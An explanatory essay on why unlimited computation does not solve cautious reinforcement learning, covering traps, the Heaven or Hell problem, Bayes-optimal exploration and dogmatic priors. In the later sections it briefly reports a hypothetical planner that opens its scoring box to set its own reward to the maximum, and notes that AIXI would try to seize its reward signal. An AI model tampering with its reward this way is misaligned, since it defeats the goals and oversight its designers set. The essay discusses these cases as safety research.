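# Cautious goal pursuit in high-stakes environments: why unlimited computation does not make safe reinforcement learning easy

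## Learning agents, unknown worlds and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that learn by trial and error how to act well in an unfamiliar world. The system, or agent, takes an action, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts its later behaviour to collect more of it. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and others that steer balloons through the stratosphere. In a board game, the worst mistake loses one game, and the agent can then play another. In other settings, a mistake can be irreversible, and an agent that learns by making mistakes may be destroyed by one.

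Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked how an agent should pursue its goals when nobody can write down every disaster it ought to avoid. They called the problem non-trivial even for an agent with arbitrary computing power, even though unlimited computation would solve many classic problems of artificial intelligence. For example, a machine with enough of it could play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the difference to the distinction between planning and learning. In a planning problem, the designer gives the agent a correct description of the world and only the calculation is hard, whereas a learner has no such description and must find out what its actions do, usually by taking them.

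### Actions, observations and rewards

At each time step, the agent picks an action from a finite set, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a reward. In Leike's example, a robot's actions are motor commands and data packets, its observations are readings from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far.

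A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. Because these probabilities depend on the whole history, one fixed policy can produce poor actions for the first hundred steps and expert ones afterwards, so the formalism doesn't need to represent learning separately. Similarly, an environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and next action. Such an environment is history-based, meaning that what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far. David Abel and colleagues use nearly the same definition in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and point out that it covers the narrower models that most researchers use.

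The main one of those is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, the latest observation, called the state, contains everything relevant to what happens next. The number of states is usually finite too. MDPs suit many video games. The Atari 2600 had only 128 bytes of memory, and for most of its games the last four frames on the screen contain all the relevant information. MDPs suit a trip to the supermarket less well, in Leike's example, because the shelves don't show which items are missing at home.

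The finite-state model has a worse defect for an agent that has to be careful. Cohen and Hutter consider a simple rule for caution, under which the agent watches a trusted person and, in each state, takes only actions that person has taken from the same state. This may be enough in a small, unchanging world. In a complex world, the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so the rule rarely permits any action. And if how the world works changes over time, an action that was safe from a given state last month may not be safe from it today.

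Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe a toy environment in which nothing recurs. The agent receives no observations, and it receives a reward of 1 only when its action is the word "prime" or "composite", whichever correctly describes the number of the current time step. A short program captures the rule completely, even though each time step occurs only once. One can force such a world into Markov form by defining the state as the entire history, but then there are infinitely many states and none ever recurs, which removes most of what makes the Markov form useful. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, say the same of ordinary life, since their reader can never return to the state that preceded reading their words. According to *Position* (2026),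 a paper on systems that keep learning after their release, an agent can never pass a history back into the environment once that history has occurred.

### What a policy is worth

Rewards arrive over an unlimited future, and their plain sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting. The agent multiplies a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is then

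V(π, ν, h) = (1 − γ) × E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the expectation, the average over all the ways events could unfold from h onwards when π picks the actions and ν supplies the observations and rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the sum in the brackets is at most 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. A constant reward of 1 gives a value of 1, and a constant reward of 0.5 gives a value of 0.5.

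How much a disaster matters to the agent depends on γ. A policy that earns the full reward for ten steps and then nothing forever has a value of about 0.096 when γ = 0.99. When γ = 0.5, the agent is less patient and the value is about 0.999, because the first ten steps carry nearly all the weight. Leike measures patience by the effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry only a chosen small share of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 and a share of one per cent, the effective horizon is 459 steps.

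### Beliefs about an unknown environment

If the agent knew its environment, it would need only computation to find the policy of highest value. Because it doesn't, it works with hypotheses called world-models, which give the probabilities of the next observation and reward for any history and action. A world-model is the same kind of mathematical object as an environment, except that it may be wrong. The model class is the set of world-models to which the agent initially gives non-zero probability, and those initial probabilities are its prior. As the history grows, the agent uses Bayes' rule to revise them into posterior probabilities. It multiplies each world-model's prior probability by the probability that the model gave to all the observations and rewards so far, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

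Suppose a delivery robot has two world-models of a footbridge. In one, the bridge is sound and creaks on 20% of unloaded crossings. In the other, the planks are rotten, and the bridge creaks on 60% of unloaded crossings and will collapse under a full load. The robot starts with a probability of 0.9 for "sound" and 0.1 for "rotten". It crosses unloaded and hears a creak. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a creak gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and dividing each product by their sum gives posteriors of 0.75 and 0.25. A second creak makes the two hypotheses equally likely, and a third raises "rotten" to 0.75. A silent crossing would have made "sound" more probable.

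Suppose a loaded crossing has value 0.9 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it is rotten, while the long way round has value 0.6 in either case. After one creak, the loaded crossing has an average value of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which is better than the detour. After two creaks, its average value falls to 0.45, which is worse. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected value, averaged over its world-models by their posterior probability. If these were the only two options, a Bayes-optimal robot that had heard one creak would carry its load onto the bridge, even though it thought the bridge had a one-in-four chance of collapsing. A fuller calculation would include the option of crossing unloaded a few more times and listening.

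All this assumes realisability, meaning that the true environment is in the model class. When the assumption fails, the posteriors need not reveal it. If the real danger is ice, which neither world-model includes, the two posteriors still sum to 1, and the robot can become nearly certain of whichever wrong hypothesis better predicts the creaks. Cohen and Hutter make realisability plausible by allowing the class to be enormous. Their leading example contains, roughly, every world-model whose probabilities a computer program can approximate. Leike gives a physical reason to think such a class is large enough, which is that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information, and the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. Leike also proves that, under realisability, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is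 following converges to the true value with probability 1, but its estimates for policies it never tries may stay wrong indefinitely.

The standard idealised agent of this type is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. Its model class contains all computable environments, and its prior favours simple ones. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so ten extra bits cut the initial weight by a factor of 1,024. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and plans with the resulting mixture, using unlimited computation. It has no separate drive to explore and gathers information when it calculates that doing so should increase its total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected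 reward averaged over all computable environments with those simplicity weights. It is not necessarily the best agent in each environment, and whether it behaves well in any particular one depends heavily on the prior. No one can build AIXI, because no computer program can carry out its calculation exactly.

### Traps, and the assumptions that remove them

A trap is a situation with poor reward from which the agent can no longer reach better ones. The loaded robot that has fallen through the bridge is in a trap. In the simplest example, a machine has two buttons and the first press determines all later rewards. One button gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives 0. Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to define the destruction of an agent. Either all its future rewards are 0, or its future observations and rewards no longer depend on its actions. The second definition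 also covers less extreme traps, in which the agent still receives a modest reward but can no longer influence it.

An environment with traps is high-stakes because a single action can do damage that no later action can repair. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They observe that nearly all of learning theory nonetheless assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error.

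One form of this assumption is the reset: training is divided into episodes, and the agent returns to the start after each one. An agent that loses an Atari game plays again, so, as Leike remarks, it has no strong reason to be careful. Bowling and Elelimy note that many benchmarks are naturally episodic, and that experimenters often divide others, such as Minecraft, into episodes for training.

The other common form concerns reachability, and it ensures that some policy can always take the agent back to a state it has left. In Leike's terms, an MDP is ergodic if the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time whatever policy it follows, and weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, at least one policy achieves this. Cohen and colleagues, like many others, use "ergodic" for the weaker condition, that every state is reachable from every other under some policy.

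Even when an agent can recover from a mistake, recovery may take too long to help. If it takes 5,000 steps and the agent has a discount factor of 0.99, recovery comes far beyond the agent's effective horizon of 459 steps, and the discounted loss is almost as large as if it were permanent. Leike therefore uses a separate condition, recoverability, which requires the value lost through earlier bad behaviour to shrink towards zero over time. With a fixed discount factor, even a weakly communicating environment can fail to meet this condition.

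### Two meanings of "ergodic"

The word "ergodic" also has a statistical meaning. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a stream of rewards ergodic when the average over many separate runs equals the average along one endless run. Their example of a non-ergodic stream is Russian roulette. Suppose the revolver has one bullet in six chambers and is spun before every round, and a player wins £1,000 for each round survived. If 600 people play one round each, about 500 of them survive, and the average winnings are about £833 per person. If one person keeps playing, the chance of surviving ten rounds is about 16%, the chance of surviving a hundred is about 1 in 83 million, and the average winnings per round over an endless sequence are zero. Nassim Taleb, in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), makes the same point with a casino. If a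 hundred gamblers play and the 28th goes bust, the 29th is unaffected, but a lone gambler who goes bust on day 28 cannot play on day 29.

Baumann and colleagues turn the game into a choice of routes. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

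The average for a single trip is misleading here, but that does not make expected reward the wrong goal. Over the whole sequence of trips, the direct route's expected total can never exceed 8,910 points, and the safe route's expected total overtakes it at the 23rd trip. An agent that knows the odds and maximises expected value over a long enough horizon already takes the safe route.

The statistical property can also hold without the reachability property, and vice versa. An agent that has pressed the wrong one of the two buttons receives 0 at every step of every run, so the two averages are equal even though the agent is in a trap. Baumann and colleagues' main example is the reverse case. A player bets on repeated coin tosses, gaining 50% of the stake on heads and losing 40% on tails. If the player stakes everything each time, expected wealth grows by 5% a round while the most likely wealth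 shrinks by about 5% a round. The averages diverge sharply, but there is no trap, because the player can stop betting at any time and a long enough run of heads recovers any loss. In the literature on cautious agents, "non-ergodic" environments are those that lack the reachability property.

### Regret, and the need to try everything

Theorists often judge a learner by its regret, which is the reward it loses relative to a reference policy that starts from the same place. In Leike's version, the regret after m steps is the highest expected total of undiscounted reward that any policy could have collected in the true environment by then, minus the learner's expected total. A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning that its regret divided by m tends to zero, so its early mistakes matter less and less to the average. After the learner presses the wrong button, its regret grows by about 1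 per step, and the average never improves. No learner can be guaranteed to avoid this if nothing marks the wrong button in advance.

The words "from the same place" matter a good deal. Suppose the delivery robot is destroyed on its 28th trip. It then falls another 80 points per trip behind a policy that started at the depot and took the safe route. But it loses nothing compared with the best that any policy could do starting with a destroyed robot. Plaut and colleagues reject this second comparison for high-stakes uses because it counts an agent as successful once it has ruined everything it could.

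Low regret requires exploration, which means taking actions for the information they may reveal. Exploitation means taking the action that already looks best. The simplest way to explore is to act at random on a small fraction ε of steps, but this works badly in complicated environments. Leike reports that the deep Q-network, a program that learned many Atari games in the mid-2010s, scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must pass several obstacles and reach a key before the first reward. Random moves almost never get that far. More deliberate methods direct the agent towards the parts of the environment it has learned least about.

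All of them push the agent to try everything, because an action it has never taken might be the best one available. An algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment of a broad class therefore cannot leave any action untested. Typical algorithms for MDPs rely on visiting every state many times, and in some proofs infinitely often. One well-known regret bound, which Leike quotes, grows in proportion to d × S × √(A × t), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the number of steps and d the "diameter", the average number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. If the environment contains a trap, the agent can never get from the trap back to the other states, so the diameter is infinite and the bound does not limit the regret.

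Leike wrote in 2016 that the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them, whereas reflexes and upbringing keep people from making many fatal mistakes. An agent could make its mistakes in a simulator or a laboratory, where somebody can always reset it. Plaut and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that it is enough. A sufficiently general agent will eventually meet a situation that the laboratory did not contain, and it must then either act without knowing the consequences or get its information from somewhere other than its own trials.

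## Why more computation does not show which untried action is safe

An agent that meets an unfamiliar situation can at least spend longer thinking about it. If Cohen and Hutter are right that caution remains a non-trivial problem even with arbitrary computing power, this is not enough. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent does not fully know how its world works.
2. Some actions are irreversible.
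3. Nobody can write down the full set of bad outcomes.
4. Computation draws out what the agent's data and definitions already contain, and adds no new data.

If all four are true, an agent may have to decide whether to take an untried action when its data don't show whether the action is disastrous and its designers haven't forbidden it. A faster computer would not help it decide, and if the action is disastrous, the agent gets no second attempt.

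Calling the problem "non-trivial" does not mean it is impossible. Cohen and Hutter offer a solution, but it requires a mentor and an assumption about the agent's model class as well as computation.

### What unlimited computation does solve

If an agent knows how its environment works and has a complete definition of the bad outcomes, it can find a cautious policy by calculation alone. It computes the expected reward and the probability of a bad outcome for every policy up to some time horizon, discards the policies that are too risky, and follows the best of the rest. With ten actions, ten possible responses from the environment and a horizon of 50 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories. That number is finite, so an unlimited computer would finish the calculation. Cohen and Hutter agree that designers who could define all the bad outcomes could simply build an agent that avoids them.

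Perfect chess is a calculation of this kind. According to *unbounded analysis*, an article on AI alignment theory, Claude Shannon described the exhaustive search in 1950, and it is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Chess is full of irreversible mistakes, such as blundering away the queen, but Shannon's ideal program has the rules and can find every trap by calculation before it moves.

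A learner can sometimes manage without being given the rules. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks questions about it, scores the answers, then shows another. A brute-force learner treats every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that contradict its observations, weights the rest by simplicity, and gives the answers that should score well according to them. MIRI concludes that, roughly speaking, people already know how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force. This does not contradict Cohen and Hutter, because the example leaves out the difficulty that concerns them. The box cannot break, and another question follows every wrong answer, so a mistake affects only one score and provides some data.

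### The Heaven or Hell problem

Hutter gave a simple example of a world where mistakes have serious consequences in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It is the machine with two buttons, with added uncertainty about which button is the good one.

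In each of two possible worlds, the agent's first action is to press button A or button B. In the first world, pressing A gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and pressing B gives 0 forever. In the second world, the rewards are swapped. The agent has no way to tell the worlds apart before it presses a button. Afterwards it can tell which world it is in, but it can no longer use the information.

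Suppose the agent's policy presses A with probability p. Its value is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. An agent that knew which world it was in would get a value of 1 in either, so the policy loses 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These losses add up to 1, so the larger is at least 1/2. If p is 0.9, for example, the losses are 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing by a fair coin toss makes the larger loss as small as possible, which is exactly 1/2.

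Computation could affect this result only through the choice of p. The agent may simulate both worlds perfectly, but however long it computes, it has the same information in both worlds and must choose the same p. For any p, at least one of the two losses is at least 1/2. This holds even for an agent that can compute things no computer program can.

The example also rules out general regret bounds. Over m steps, any policy has an expected regret of at least m/2 in one of the two worlds, so its regret there grows in proportion to time. Both worlds are very simple, so any broad class of environments will contain them, and no guarantee can cover the whole class. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter say that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

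Hutter contrasts acting with predicting. A weather forecaster learns tomorrow's weather whether or not the forecast was right, and the forecast does not change the weather. Hutter calls such environments passive, and general learners have good guarantees in them. An agent that acts learns only what followed from the action it took, so it may fail many times even without traps. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of N actions ever earns a reward, and the agent has to try them one by one. For any fixed order, there is a world in which the agent fails N − 1 times before it succeeds. If the actions are 20-bit codes, that is 1,048,575 failures, however fast the agent computes.

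### More data about other actions

In Heaven or Hell, the agent has no data when it chooses. A long record doesn't help either if it contains nothing relevant to the untried action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this for agents that learn by watching. A demonstrator always takes action 0 and gets a reward of 1/2. Action 1 would give 1 in one possible world and 0 in the other. A learner that takes action 1 with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)/2 in the first world and p/2 in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/4. More demonstrations don't lower this bound, because they are the same in both worlds.

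A learner that copies the demonstrator exactly has p = 0. It never does worse than the demonstrator, but it misses out on a further 1/2 in the world where action 1 is better. A single real trial of action 1 would reveal which world the learner is in. That is a good solution if the learner can tolerate one bad result, but if action 1 might lead to a trap, the learner needs to avoid trying it.

Even a very small step in a new direction can lose value. *Dynamics of Hidden Learning Structure* (2026) gives an example in which the agent chooses a number a between −1 and 1, and the value of the choice is a − a² in one world and −a − a² in the other. A step of a = 0.1 gains 0.09 in the first world and loses 0.11 in the second. Smaller steps carry smaller risks, but every step other than zero loses something in one of the worlds, and a step of zero gains nothing. The agent's past is the same in both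 worlds, so no rule that uses only that past can guarantee a gain in both.

A better reasoner might still find clues in the old data that others have missed. This is the best objection to the premise that computation adds no data, and it is partly right. The delivery robot on the footbridge might analyse the sound of each creak and find that rotten planks creak at a lower pitch. With unlimited computation, it would extract everything the recordings contain. Bayes' rule shows where this process stops. For two world-models ν₁ and ν₂ and a history h,

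posterior odds of ν₁ against ν₂ = prior odds × P(h | ν₁) / P(h | ν₂)

Here P(h | ν) is the probability of the observations and rewards in h under world-model ν. If this probability is the same under both world-models, the fraction equals 1 and the agent's odds do not change. Any world-model that fits the data can be turned into another that fits equally well by adding a clause that sets all rewards to 0 from the moment the agent first takes some untried action. A preference for simple models would favour the original, but that preference comes from the prior and does not establish that the world is simple in this respect.

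### Simulating the action first

Engineers often test dangerous actions in a simulator, which needs a description of the world. Unlimited computation would let an agent run a simulation of any size, but it would not supply facts missing from that description. To simulate whether the bridge will hold, the robot must already know whether the planks are rotten. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can simulate both worlds exactly, but the best button is different in each, so it still doesn't know which to press.

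Simulations work well when people have already measured the facts that matter, but they can miss dangers that depend on facts nobody thought to include. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a real circuit board. One design did not use the board's capacitors, which human designers consider essential. Instead, its circuit tracks worked as a radio receiver, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A virtual board would not have revealed this possibility, however fast the computer running it, unless its programmers had thought to simulate radio reception.

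The agent could also allow for errors in its simulator. Cohen and Hutter discuss earlier work on robust planning, in which the agent considers a range of possible transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another) and plans for the worst case in that range. These methods assume that the agent knows the probabilities approximately for every state. To learn them from experience, someone would have to visit every state, including the failures the plan is supposed to avoid.

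### How people avoid cliffs

An intelligent agent can recognise an irreversible mistake in advance. People know to stay away from a cliff edge without having fallen off one, but they already have a lot of information about cliffs by the time they get there. They have fallen off chairs and watched things break, and other people have warned them.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares AIXI with Google's self-driving car. You would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Google's car has only an ordinary computer, but it drives better than AIXI with unlimited computation because its designers gave it knowledge of roads.

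People also generalise from small falls to large ones. Plaut and colleagues formalise this idea as an assumption called local generalization: what the agent learns in one state carries over to nearby states, less reliably as the distance between them grows. The assumption is reasonable in many settings, but whether it holds depends on the world. On a snow-covered ridge, solid ground and an overhanging shelf of snow can look almost identical. If the agent measures distance by appearance, it will treat the two as close, and the assumption will fail in a case where the agent needs it to avoid a fall.

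Even when the assumption is true, it may not help in very unfamiliar situations. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The policy's reward is at most 1, has no lower limit, and changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. They proved that if the agent faces T situations, all at distance T from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

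The proof again compares two worlds. In one, the policy earns a reward of 1 everywhere. In the other, its reward falls steadily with distance, to 1 − LT in the situations the agent faces. If L is 1 and T is 1,000, an agent that never follows the policy misses out on 1,000 points in the first world, and one that follows it once loses 999 points in the second. Doing nothing is safe here, but the agent does not learn what would have happened if it had acted.

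### Learning from people what counts as bad

Writing down all the bad outcomes is difficult partly because even one outcome can be hard to define in a form the agent can use. MIRI imagines a computer the size of Jupiter with the very simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms that each have covalent bonds to four others. But the brute-force learner's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that output observations and rewards. Nothing in such a program is labeled "carbon atom", so the learner has no way to count the diamonds in a predicted future. A rule such as "never injure anyone" would have the same problem.

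An incomplete list can also be dangerous when the planner is powerful. MIRI returns to the box that scores answers and supposes that someone could open it. A planner that searches every possible sequence of actions will then probably find one that opens the box and sets the score to its maximum. Unless the designers thought to forbid this, more computation makes the bad outcome more likely, because a weaker planner might never have found that sequence.

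If designers cannot write the list, the agent might learn from people's judgments by showing them many outcomes, asking which are bad and generalising from the answers. This is a sensible way to get information the agent did not have, but it requires assumptions about how people's answers relate to what they want. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) discusses Daniel Dewey's proposal for "value learners", agents that learn preferences they do not initially know. Such an agent could in principle learn any preferences, provided its designers tell it what counts as evidence about them. For example, if a user clicks "approve" without reading, the agent needs a way to decide whether the click shows approval.

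A supervisor may also fail to notice that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, as Cohen and Hutter point out. They might still trust the same supervisor never to carry out such a sequence, because it is too complicated to stumble into by accident. A person's behaviour can therefore be a safer source of information than their verdict on a plan. Moreover, learning what is bad does not tell the agent what its actions will do, so it can know that Hell is bad without knowing which button leads there.

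### Three ways out

Plaut and colleagues classify existing theoretical results by the assumption each makes to get around Heaven or Hell. Some assume the agent can recover from every error, others that it has prior knowledge, and others that it gets external help.

Suppose first that Hell has an exit. An agent that presses the wrong button gets no reward for two steps while it returns and presses the other one. With a discount factor of 0.99, its loss is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. Without the exit, it could not guarantee a loss below 0.5. Resets and reachability assumptions both provide such exits. Plaut and colleagues also place in this category the lenient standard of judging an agent only from wherever it has ended up. Hutter considers such a standard in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It counts pressing the wrong button as one wrong decision, not as the loss of all future rewards. He calls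 this fairer because the agent had too little information to decide correctly. That is a good reason not to blame the agent, but it does not prevent the loss of future rewards.

Prior knowledge is like a label on the buttons. If the label is right 99% of the time in both worlds, an agent that follows it has an expected loss of 0.01 in each, and reading the label takes almost no computation. In some of the work that Plaut and colleagues review, the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are catastrophic. In other work, it knows one completely safe policy and also gets periodic resets. Liaw and Plaut discuss a weaker form of prior knowledge, in which the agent knows only one safe fallback action. Methods that use a fallback generally also assume that a single violation of the safety rule does only limited damage, and that the fallback satisfies the rule by a known margin.

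External help comes from a mentor who knows which action to take, or who can at least be trusted to choose well. Help alone may not be enough, because if no situation ever recurs exactly, a mentor's advice about today's situation is no use tomorrow unless the agent can generalise from it. Plaut and colleagues therefore combine a mentor with local generalization, the assumption that similar states call for similar actions. They describe their agent as having no prior knowledge of its environment, although this assumption is itself a substantial piece of information. Cohen and Hutter combine a mentor with a prior over a very large model class.

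### Why theorists grant unlimited computation

Although nobody has an unlimited computer, designing agents for one separates the question of what an agent should compute from how to compute it. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must conceal a human operator. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move does not follow necessarily from the move before it. Shannon's exhaustive search showed how a machine could do it in principle. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, without searching the full tree. *Unbounded analysis* concludes that someone who can't describe a solution even for an unlimited computer does not yet understand what the program must do.

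A precise idealisation also makes disagreements easier to settle. According to the same article, when critics pointed out that AIXI would try to take control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant something else, because the definition was complete. Muehlhauser and Hibbard call such research exploratory engineering, and compare it to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on what mechanical computers could and could not do, several years before anyone built one.

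The method is especially strong for impossibility results. Any agent that somebody builds will also press A with some probability p, so it has the same minimum loss if it faces the same two possibilities. A real system may start with enough knowledge to rule one of them out, as a self-driving car does with many of the dangers on a road. But if both remain open, better hardware won't lower the minimum loss.

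Positive results transfer less easily, because a theorem about an agent that considers every world-model may fail for a program that considers a few thousand. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is intractable, and say only that practical approximations may preserve its properties. Nobody can run the ideal program, so conceptual errors may survive longer than they would in working code. An idealisation can also remove the problem it was meant to study. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of a theorist who wants to know how an agent could safely design its own successor, and assumes that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. The agent must then be larger than the successor, so the analysis no longer covers the difficult case, in which the agent has to trust a more capable machine.

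Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object to perfect rationality as a foundation for AI because its requirements are impossible to satisfy, and they blame it for a wide gap between theory and practice. They propose looking instead for the best program that a given machine can run. This standard accounts for the machine's limits, but the best program still has to choose between untried actions A and B without knowing which is safe.

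AIXI also stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it. A real agent runs on a computer that its own actions can damage. Omitting this possibility is a serious flaw in a theory of caution, because destroying that computer is one of the irreversible mistakes an agent can make. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies how AIXI fails as a model of an agent that is part of its world, and proves failures for a variant that treats its own actions as part of the sequence to be predicted.

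## What a perfect Bayesian agent does, and how far it depends on its prior

One could object to Cohen and Hutter that theorists already know how an agent should behave in a high-stakes environment. It should choose the policy with the highest expected value given everything it has observed. On this view, the only obstacle to building such an agent is the amount of computation it needs.

In the notation used so far, the Bayes-optimal policy after a history h is the policy π that maximises

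Σ_ν w(ν | h) × V(π, ν, h)

The sum runs over every world-model ν in the model class. The weight w(ν | h) is the posterior probability of ν, and V(π, ν, h) is the value that π would have if ν were true. AIXI follows this rule with a universal prior, which gives non-zero probability to every computable environment. Given a prior, the formula determines the agent's policy after every possible history, apart from ties. Even in Heaven or Hell, if the agent thinks button A is the good one with probability 0.6, it presses A, and no other policy has a higher expected value.

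The rule also accounts for the value of exploring. After one creak, the delivery robot on the footbridge compared 0.675 for carrying its load across with 0.6 for the detour. Suppose it can also cross unloaded once more and listen, and that unloaded crossings are always safe. With probability 0.3 it hears a creak and takes the detour, worth 0.6. With probability 0.7 it hears nothing, its confidence that the bridge is sound rises to 0.857, and the loaded crossing is then worth 0.771. The plan's expected value is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.771 ≈ 0.72, minus a small penalty for the delay, so a patient robot listens again before deciding whether to carry its load across.

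For this reason, Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploration and exploitation "implicitly". AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### When another test is no longer worthwhile

Cohen and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. At each step, the agent chooses between action 0, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and action 1, which gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 always gives 0. It assigns 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each possible starting step i, so step 0 gets 1/4 and step 1 gets 1/12. Its discount factor is 0.9.

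An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 0, keeps taking it if the reward is 1, and otherwise switches permanently to action 0. With probability 1/4 it receives 1 at every step. With probability 3/4 it receives 0 at step 0 and 0.5 at every later step, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

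Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of "never" to 102/103, or about 99%. Even if every other world gave the maximum value of 1, one more test would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455. That is less than the 0.5 the agent gets by staying with action 0, so it never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a failed test at step 9 would have been enough to stop it.

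If action 1 starts giving reward at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward forever and never finds out. Cohen and colleagues still think it can be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, because an agent that must eventually learn the best policy in every environment has to keep testing until something destroys or disables it. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not test this, although it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out.

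In the example, the agent loses only half a point if a test fails. Suppose instead that an agent can safely get a reward of r per step, and that an untried action leads to a reward of 1 per step forever with probability q and 0 forever otherwise. The untried action has an expected reward of q per step, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes it whenever q is greater than r. With r = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it accepts a 40% chance of permanent ruin. If the agent has no data relevant to the action, q comes entirely from its prior.

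### Dogmatic priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how far a prior can control what an agent does. The construction starts with a policy, called the dogma, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the weighted average of all the world-models in AIXI's class. The dogma can be any policy that a computer program can follow, however foolish. The paper then defines a world-model ν that gives the same probabilities as ξ while the agent obeys the dogma, but gives a reward of 0 forever from the first time the agent disobeys. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. This prior is still universal because ξ includes every computable environment.

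As long as the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict its observations equally well, so no amount of experience changes their relative weights, and the posterior probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. If the agent disobeyed, it would get nothing according to ν and at most 1 according to ξ, so disobedience is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01. Obedience is the only Bayes-optimal choice for as long as the dogma has an expected value above 0.01 under ξ.

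Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and the dogma gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior averages 1/3 forever, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. It never discovers its mistake because the mistake concerns only policies it doesn't try. The threat works only on an agent that considers rewards beyond the next one. If AIXI considers only the next reward, it predicts the bits well.

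Bayes-optimality therefore rules out very little by itself. Leike and Hutter proved that, for any computable policy and any margin of error, there is a universal prior with a Bayes-optimal agent whose value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for any policy, computable or not, there is a prior that makes it strictly optimal to follow that policy throughout. Under one universal prior, doing nothing is nearly optimal. Under another, all policies are equally good over a finite lifetime, because the world-models in effect scramble the agent's actions with a random key before responding to them.

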